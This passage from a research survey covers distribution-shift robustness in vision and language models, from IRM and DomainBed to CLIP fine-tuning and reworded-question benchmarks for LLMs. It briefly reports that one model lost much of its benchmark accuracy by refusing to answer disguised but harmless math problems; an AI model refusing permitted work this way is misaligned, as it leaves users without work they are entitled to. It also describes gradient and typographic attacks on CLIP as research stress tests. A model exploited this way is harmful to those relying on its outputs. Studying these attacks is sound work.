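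The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations are reversed. The proof shows that such predictors exist but not that training would find one, so experiments are needed to measure the practical damage.

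### Widening the training data by altering it

Data augmentation requires knowing which changes to an input leave its label correct. RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen operations, such as rotating a photo or changing its colours, at a set strength. AugMix blends several altered copies of a photo and trains the network to give similar predictions for different versions of it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way of removing features. If colours change at random during training, a network cannot rely on green to identify a cow. This helps if colour is a spurious cue, but it would harm a network that has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

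Simple operations can't turn a summer photo into a winter one. Alexander Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses learned models of natural variation for such changes. A generator $G(x,\delta)$ learns from images taken under different conditions to redraw a photo $x$ under the conditions set by $\delta$. One way to use it is to train the classifier on the worst setting:

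$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(G(x_i,\delta)),y_i\big)$$

This is adversarial training with $x+\delta$ replaced by the output of a generator, $G(x,\delta)$, so the attacker changes the weather or the stain on a tissue sample instead of individual pixels. The changes can be far larger than 3% per pixel. But the generator's training data must include the relevant kind of variation, and the generator must not change what the picture shows. Robey trained generators on several datasets, including the tumour and satellite images from WILDS.

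### Adapting after deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a network on the new data, without labels. The simplest form recalculates the averages that the network uses to centre its internal features. Suppose one feature averages 1 for camels and −1 for cows, with random variation of standard deviation 0.5, and the network labels an image "camel" when the feature is positive. Its accuracy is 97.7%. A new camera adds 1 to every value of this feature. The cows then average 0, so the network misclassifies half of them. In a batch with equal numbers of cows and camels, the new average is 1, and subtracting it restores the original accuracy.

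The same correction lowers accuracy if the mix of animals has changed instead of the camera. At a desert reserve where 95% of the animals are camels, the feature averages 0.9. Subtracting this leaves the camels at 0.1, and accuracy on them falls from 97.7% to 58%. A very small batch causes a similar problem, because its average depends heavily on which animals are in it.

Other methods change the network's weights to make its predictions more confident, usually by lowering their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. This helps if most of the predictions are already right. But if a network answers "camel" with certainty for every photo, its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so the objective does not prevent the network from collapsing to a single answer. The risk is greatest when the network makes many errors at the start,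 when a batch contains mostly one class, or when updates continue for a long time and each one builds on earlier mistakes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought adapting networks at test time was promising. One early method, ARM, trains a network in advance to adapt to batches of unlabelled data. In tests by Ye and colleagues, ARM averaged 69.3% accuracy on four datasets with mainly diversity shift, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training.

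### Comparisons on equal terms

New methods often look good because their inventors tune them more carefully than the baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to remove this advantage. It includes seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photos, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each of nine methods, and repeated the experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

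No method beat ordinary training (ERM) by more than one point on average, regardless of the rule for choosing settings. With a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with the best published result of 84.5%.

Ye and colleagues asked whether averaging over different kinds of shift hid real gains. In their benchmark, OoD-Bench, they tested 16 methods separately on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's margin of error, and lost a point for each on which it fell short by more than that. CORAL and MMD, which appear in the table, try to give the network's internal features the same distribution in every domain.

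| Method | DomainBed average | OoD-Bench score, diversity shift | OoD-Bench score, correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | 66.0% | −1 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | −1 | +1 |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 0 | −1 |
| MMD | 66.8% | +2 | −1 |

Three of the methods beat ERM on diversity shift and two others beat it on correlation shift, but all five did worse than ERM on the other kind of shift.

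This pattern is weaker than it looks, because the scores ignore how large each difference is. On PACS, where ERM's margin of error was 0.0, a method earned a full point for beating ERM by 0.1 percentage points. Both positive scores for correlation shift came entirely from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. On the more realistic datasets with correlation shift, no method beat ERM by much. The results are therefore better evidence that purpose-built methods rarely help than that improving on one kind of shift requires doing worse on the other.

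Group DRO's poor results on DomainBed are consistent with its success on Waterbirds because the groups were defined differently. In DomainBed each domain was a group, whereas in Waterbirds each group was a combination of bird type and background, chosen by people who knew which correlation would not hold at test time.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models using 26 methods to test what happens when several kinds of distribution shift occur at once. They controlled the shifts in five datasets, for instance by making an object's colour correlate with its shape in training while leaving out some background colours. Three more datasets had real shifts in wildlife, satellite and tumour images. The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet-18, with and without pretraining on ImageNet.

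| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AugMix | 69.0% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Simple augmentations did best overall, but they didn't help on the real datasets when networks started from scratch. With pretraining, their lead on those datasets was small. The four augmentation methods averaged 68.3%, and four methods designed for networks trained on a single domain averaged 67.8%.

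These results conflict less with those of DomainBed than they may seem to, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method random crops, flips and colour changes on all but the MNIST datasets. Their strong ERM baseline therefore already included augmentation. Jeon and colleagues treated augmentation as a separate method, which made its benefit visible.

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues also found that a method which helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others. The two studies compared different methods on different datasets, and Jeon and colleagues included general-purpose augmentations that Ye and colleagues did not rank. Spurious correlations were the hardest shift in the 2025 study, and adding other shifts to them hardly lowered accuracy further.

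### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, such as the strength $\lambda$ of the IRM penalty, and someone has to choose them without seeing the new distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to do this. One picks the settings that score best on held-out examples from the training domains. Another leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the missing one. The last uses labelled examples from the test domain, which would not normally be available. The choice made a large difference on Colored MNIST:

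| Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has a clear advantage only if labels from the test domain can be used to choose the model. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the last. When the last domain is the test, a network that uses colour scores 85% on the training domains and 10% on the test. Choosing by accuracy on the training domains therefore selects the network that uses colour. Holding out one training domain for validation doesn't help, because colour is still more accurate than shape there.

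Choosing settings on the test domain raised ERM's average score over all seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%, a bigger gain than any method achieved over ERM when both used the same selection rule. Ye and colleagues also used test data to choose settings on Colored MNIST and CelebA, so IRM's score of 60.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ERM, depends on information a user would rarely have.

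A better selection rule can't remove the difficulty entirely, because any rule has to assume something about how the new data relate to the old. The training data can't confirm that assumption, just as they can't distinguish Zhao's two worlds, which differ only where there are no training data. Researchers working on spurious correlations usually avoid the problem by choosing a method's settings on validation data with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should also train on them, as last-layer retraining does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that the easiest way to get a network trained on photos to recognise cartoons would be to collect and label a few cartoons.

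## Larger and more varied training data as a remedy

Varied training images need not be labelled by hand, because the web already holds cartoons, sketches, blurry photos and most other kinds of picture, usually with text beside them that can serve as a label. A network trained on enough of these pictures may rarely receive an input unlike its training data.

OpenAI tried this in 2021 with CLIP, which learned from 400 million web images and their captions. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers $u$, and the other turns a text into a list $v$ of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image ends up closer to its own caption than to the other captions. With every list scaled to length 1, the loss for image $i$ is

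$$-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how heavily near misses count. A matching term does the same for each caption. To classify photos, a user only has to supply the names of the classes, as OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement explains. CLIP encodes "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks whichever is closer to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

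The table gives accuracies that Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured for two ResNet-50s.

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 22.2% | 35.5% |
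| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.8% | 22.8% |

On the rebuilt test set, CLIP lost 7 points and the ordinary network lost 13. The ordinary network was still 10 points more accurate there, so CLIP had effective robustness without being the better classifier. On renditions, though, CLIP was ahead by 25 points. (The last row flatters CLIP, because the makers of ImageNet-A chose photos that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.)

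### Which part of the recipe mattered

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of the images, the captions, the loss function, and the prompts used in testing.

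They ruled out size because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already found that more images from the same source add no effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photos. They trained one network on these captions using CLIP's method, and another on the usual class labels for the same photos. Both followed the same trend and were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's own text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. The caption-trained network reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this comparison alone might not settle whether captions improve robustness.

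The reverse experiment used 14.8 million captioned Flickr photos, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the photos without their captions, teaching it to match altered versions of the same photo. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photos whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

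The loss function made little difference either. Networks trained on ImageNet with several losses from the same family as CLIP's had almost no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues found that where changes to the prompts raised effective robustness, they did so only by making the classifier worse. To see how this can happen, suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on ImageNet and 64.2% on the rebuilt test set, and we make it guess at random on a tenth of the photos. Its scores fall to about 68.4% and 57.7%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 55.7% on the rebuilt test set for a network that scores 68.4% on ImageNet, so the random guessing has raised the network's effective robustness by two points.

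That left the source of the images. Captions had helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI collect varied images without paying anyone to label them.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, which compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, followed the same trends, while models trained on OpenAI's collection followed different ones. Neither source was better on every factor. LAION models did better on unusual shapes, for instance, and OpenAI's on unusual poses and backgrounds. CLIP models as a group had more effective robustness than other networks on six of ten such factors, but less on pose and on objects only partly in view.

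### Removing the closest images

One possible reason the source of the training data matters is that the web contains the test images, or pictures very like them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION had up to 69% accuracy on sketches with near-duplicates there, and 35% on sketches with no close match.

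To measure how much this mattered, they made LAION as unlike the test images as ImageNet is. They scored the similarity $s$ of two images by how closely an existing CLIP model's lists of numbers for them agreed. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, and then removed every web image $x$ that was more similar still:

$$s(t,x)\;>\;\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

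The starting dataset consisted of about 201 million images from LAION, with its internal duplicates removed, and the ImageNet training set. Web images were then removed if they were too similar to a test image. For example, if the ImageNet photo closest to a sketch of a camel had a similarity of 0.6 to it, every web image with a higher similarity to that sketch was removed. A separate CLIP model was trained from scratch on each reduced version of the dataset.

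| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| To six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell by about 5 points, but it was still about 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of a network trained on ImageNet alone with the same ImageNet accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not be the main explanation for CLIP's advantage, and that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and diverse dataset.

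### Removing a whole style

Their method removed sketches that resembled a test sketch but left millions of other drawings in the training set. In 2023 they thought the boundaries of a style were too unclear to remove one completely. The same group tried a year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They sorted LAION into natural images, which keep fine texture, and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, whose texture is flat or simplified. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers. They then kept only the images that the classifiers were confident about, with a threshold chosen to make 98% of the selections correct. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed the two styles.

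They trained CLIP models of the same design on 57 million images each:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set had none, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The ratio between the first and last rows stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photos would close the gap. Even the 17.8% may be too high, because a 98% threshold lets through about a million images that should have been filtered out.

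Training on photos did help the models recognise drawings, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions in their training set to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on natural images also kept its full effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which all consist of photos.

The two results are consistent, although the group presents the later one as a direct challenge to the earlier one. After the 2023 filtering, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still clear renditions, compared with 7.9% before. For a test sketch of a camel, the filter removed the most similar web sketches, but a model could still learn how drawings look from sketches of dogs, and how camels look from photos. So CLIP depends heavily on having seen the same style, but not on having seen nearly the same picture. The later experiment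 undermines the idea that the diversity of photos alone had taught CLIP to cope with styles it had never seen.

Larger and more varied training data also changes which test sets count as out-of-distribution (OOD), because a test set is OOD only relative to some training set. ImageNet-Sketch is a large shift for a network trained on ImageNet, which contains few drawings. CLIP's training data includes sketches, though they make up a smaller share of it than of the test set, so what Ye and colleagues call diversity shift has mostly gone. A high score still matters to someone who wants to classify sketches, but it is weak evidence of how well CLIP handles images that are rare on the web. In tests by Singh and colleagues, CLIP did no better than guessing on tumour images when given only the class names.

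CLIP's remaining robustness on ObjectNet could also come from training on similar images, since web users photograph cluttered rooms from odd angles and the experiment did not filter those photos out.

### Distortions the web doesn't contain

ImageNet-C has the same problem, since the web is full of noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photos. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models trained on web data handle unexpected distortions. Training on similar photos does not guarantee success, however, and Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's zero-shot models did no better on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks. For their new dataset, Li, Klein and colleagues designed six distortions that are very unlikely to occur online. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photos, grouped into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, which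 produced over 130,000 images.

The table shows results for a large vision transformer before and after further training on the distortions. The model was first pretrained on 2 billion web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | rebuilds the photo from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the photo as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
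| Glitched | shifts strips of the image and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the photo with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | covers the photo with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The same model was 99.8% accurate on undistorted photos, so the distortions lowered its accuracy by about 43 points on average. The second column of scores shows that most of the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object.

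Li and colleagues tested 19 students on these distorted images in a darkened laboratory, showing each image for 2.5 seconds, and collected 11,400 answers. For each distortion, they compared the best person with the best of 58 models. The two scored about the same on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although the person did better on the strongest version of the lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had beaten every model on distorted images by a wide margin.

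The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 rather than the best of 19, and people with more time might do better. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. Agreement between their mistakes ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues people ignore, including the background. Still, some web-trained models cope with distortions they have almost certainly never seen, at least when the underlying image is a photo and there are only 16 classes, which goes against a simple reading of the experiment with renditions.

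*OODBench* (2026) tested chatbots that accept images. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.7% on in-distribution images, 74.9% on one set of OOD images and 58.9% on a harder one. Guessing would score about 50%. Google's Gemini scored 77.3% and 57.0% on the same OOD sets. Prompting Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on the harder set to 68.9% but lowered its score on the easier set to 68.6%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

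### What fine-tuning costs

Where class names alone aren't enough, as with the tumour images, users have to fine-tune, which improves the model on its new task but usually makes it less robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost some of their robustness to natural shifts but kept a significant part. But ImageNet is large, and most people who fine-tune have far less data.

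Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB to measure the loss of robustness. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned a network on one of the eight, measured how its accuracy on the other seven changed, and repeated this for each dataset. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet itself beforehand, so they could already recognise the classes.

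The accuracies in the table are the average starting accuracies plus the average changes, for vision transformers of the same size. The models that used the two ImageNet collections were trained with altered images and a penalty on large weights.

| Pretraining data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer only | WiSE-FT | Average of four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 41.8% | 43.1% | 42.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
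| Larger ImageNet, 14 million | 56.6% | 51.1% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI's collection, 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% | 58.6% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| LAION, 2 billion | 60.4% | 22.3% | 58.4% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

The two networks with the most pretraining data started out ahead, but after ordinary fine-tuning they were about 20 points less accurate on the other datasets than a network trained only on ImageNet.

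A high starting point can't be the whole reason for the drop, because the network pretrained on 14 million images began only about 4 points lower and lost 5.5 points instead of 38. The CLIP training method doesn't explain it either, because the loss in smaller CLIP models grew with the amount of pretraining data, from 7.3 points after 100 million LAION images to 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's own validation photos did similar damage, so unfamiliar styles aren't the explanation. Hwang and colleagues also saw the collapse with a much smaller learning rate.

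The size of the fine-tuning set mattered. A CLIP model fine-tuned on only a few ImageNet photos per class became less accurate on both the shifted datasets and ImageNet. The researchers don't know why more pretraining makes a network so much more vulnerable to this loss of accuracy. The pattern is not universal, since they cite earlier work by Ramanujan and colleagues on the WILDS datasets in which more pretraining data did help after fine-tuning.

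### Averaging the weights

The main repair is to mix the fine-tuned network with the original. WiSE-FT, which did well in the tests by Singh and colleagues, takes an average of every weight:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original network, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Suppose a linear classifier answers "cow" when its score is positive, and its original weights are 1 for the animal's shape and 0.2 for the background. After fine-tuning on cows that all stand on grass, the weights are 1.2 and 1.4. A cow's shape counts as +1, and the background counts as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A cow on sand therefore scores 0.8 with the original classifier but −0.2 with the fine-tuned one, which misclassifies it. With $\alpha=0.5$ the weights are 1.1 and 0.8, so a cow on sand scores 0.3 and is classified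 correctly, while a cow on grass scores 1.9, compared with 1.2 for the original.

In a linear classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Deep networks aren't linear, and averaging two unrelated ones usually produces a network that doesn't work. Averaging can work here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and often doesn't move them far. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the two.

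On ImageNet-RIB, WiSE-FT turned a loss of 5.5 points into a gain of 1.7 for the network pretrained on 14 million images, but only reduced the loss from 38.1 points to 21.6 for the network pretrained on 2 billion. Hwang and colleagues reduced the latter loss further, to 17.9 points, by averaging four networks: the original, an ordinarily fine-tuned copy, and two copies trained with penalties for forgetting. One penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered before fine-tuning, and the other discourages changes to the network's original outputs. Fine-tuning changed the internal representations of the web-trained networks unusually strongly, even in early layers, which may be why averaging recovered a smaller share of the loss.

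Retraining only the last layer lost just 2.0 points, but such networks tended to learn the new task less well. The right choice of method, and of $\alpha$, therefore depends on how much accuracy on the new task matters. Tu and colleagues studied CLIP models fine-tuned on the much larger ImageNet training set and judged WiSE-FT one of the two best-balanced methods. The other retrains the last layer first and then the whole network. On ImageNet-RIB, that method lost 37.1 points with the LAION network, almost as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

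### Attacks on CLIP

Web-scale pretraining has not made CLIP harder to attack. Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP models and ordinary ImageNet networks on 1,000 ImageNet photos, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. These are the results for two vision transformers of the same design:

| Attack | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None (full validation set) | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| One gradient step | 22.0% | 10.2% |
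| Repeated gradient steps | 2.1% | 0% |
| Repeated steps, computed on another network | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| Search without access to gradients | 72.0% | 41.0% |

All six CLIP models tested, including ones several times larger, scored 0% when attacked with repeated gradient steps. It also took a smaller change to fool the CLIP transformer than the ordinary network. For the typical photo, one attack method needed to change brightness values by up to 1.2 on the 0 to 255 scale to fool the ordinary network, but by only 0.2 to fool CLIP.

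CLIP held up well against attacks computed on another network. The CLIP version of ResNet-101 was 56.7% accurate against them, compared with 51.7% for the ordinary version, even though it was 14 points less accurate on clean photos. This may only mean that CLIP's features differ from those of the network used to compute the attacks. An attacker who can query CLIP itself succeeds much more often, even without access to its gradients.

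The comparison between CLIP and the ordinary networks shows that training on 400 million varied images isn't enough to make a network resistant to attack. Carmon and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale, where half a million extra images made networks more robust only in combination with adversarial training. The comparison can't show that the extra data made CLIP more fragile, because CLIP also differs from the ordinary networks in its loss function and in how it chooses a class.

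Training on captions also made a new attack possible, one that needs no mathematics. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each photo, for instance "boathouse" over a bald eagle. They report an average performance drop of 34.7% for CLIP models, which were much more vulnerable than ordinary networks. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words helps a model match images with captions, but the words become a spurious feature when an attacker chooses them.

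## Language models under reworded questions and attack

It is hard to tell which test questions are out-of-distribution for a large language model. Developers train these models on much of the text on the web and rarely publish the collection, so outsiders usually can't compare a test question with the training data, as they can compare a test photo with ImageNet's training photos. Even with the full collection, the distinction would be unclear, because the web includes exam papers, forum arguments and many kinds of spelling mistakes, and nearly any question resembles something in it. Some test questions appear there word for word with their answers.

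Researchers therefore often take questions that models can already answer and change them in ways that shouldn't matter. Some changes, such as renaming the people in a word problem, keep the answer the same. Others, such as changing the numbers, require a new answer but the same method. Researchers can run these tests without knowing the training data, because they are comparing a model's answers to two versions of the same question.

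### New numbers and new names

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changes the numbers in arithmetic problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, so the total is 30 + 30/5 = 36. A language model works out the formula, proposes new numbers and plans the edits, and a program calculates the new answer.

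They changed only questions that GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, had already answered correctly. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, and MAWPS, a set of generally shorter ones. The "original" columns cover every question they tried, and the "new numbers" columns cover only those they changed successfully.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
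|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

Barker and colleagues measure every drop from 100%, which gives losses of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K. Only GPT-OSS had scored 100% on the original versions, and it might have missed a few on a second try. Questions that GPT-OSS could solve should be easier than average, as the higher scores on MAWPS suggest, yet all three models did worse on the changed GSM8K questions than on GSM8K as a whole. The new numbers therefore probably lowered their scores somewhat. A few of the changed questions may also be faulty. Automatic checks rejected 61% of the GSM8K candidates, and nobody checked all the rest by hand.

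Small models can fail after even slighter changes. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 677 GSM8K problems. New names turned a right answer into a wrong one on 18 to 27% of problems, depending on the model. Writing numbers differently, such as "60 percent" for "60%", did so on 40 to 63%. (These figures leave out any wrong answers that became right.)

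The failures also differed inside the three networks. Han and colleagues took 60 failures from each model and replaced some of the model's internal values, one layer at a time, with the values it had produced for the original question. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of the strongest models of 2026.

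### Problems in disguise

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The transformations make the text much harder to read without changing the mathematics. For example, they reverse the letters of each word, mix two problems together word by word, or write the text into a grid in a zigzag. Each comes with an explanation of how to undo it, except one that only adds double negatives.

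Of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The other five models have public weights: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, GPT-OSS 120B and two sizes of OpenReasoning-Nemotron. Their average losses reached 54%, and on some transformations a model's accuracy fell to zero.

Replacing words with other words lowered accuracy only a little when the models were given a key. Rearranging letters lowered it far more, probably because language models process text as tokens, and scrambled words split into unfamiliar ones. When the text of the AIME 2024 problems ran back and forth along rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of them and Qwen3 solved 16%. When it ran up and down columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

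Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to the usual layout of text. But a model that can't unscramble a problem can't attempt the mathematics, so a low score may be weak evidence about its reasoning. Some models also wrote at length without making progress. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on one transformation and solved none of the problems, and any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit was counted as wrong.

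A second experiment avoided the need for unscrambling by giving the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models became less accurate on that last problem as the number of earlier problems grew.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. More than half of the questions include an image. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

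The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times. If $c_j$ of its six answers to question $j$ were right, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A single wrong answer among the 24 reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. The table shows the best model from each of the three companies and the weakest of all 18 models. Its last two columns give the strict score on two types of question.

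| Model | Single try | Strict score | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always missed, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

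Small changes to a question can still affect whether the best models answer correctly, although original questions and their variants were about equally hard overall. Each family contained four versions of a question. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one version, often the same one for different companies' models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

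A language model that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed about 73% of them to misreading an image and another 8% to cases where the tested model solved a familiar version of a puzzle and ignored the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. A second model agreed with it on 84% of the causes. More reasoning did little to reduce image misreading. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, where people found the questions easiest.

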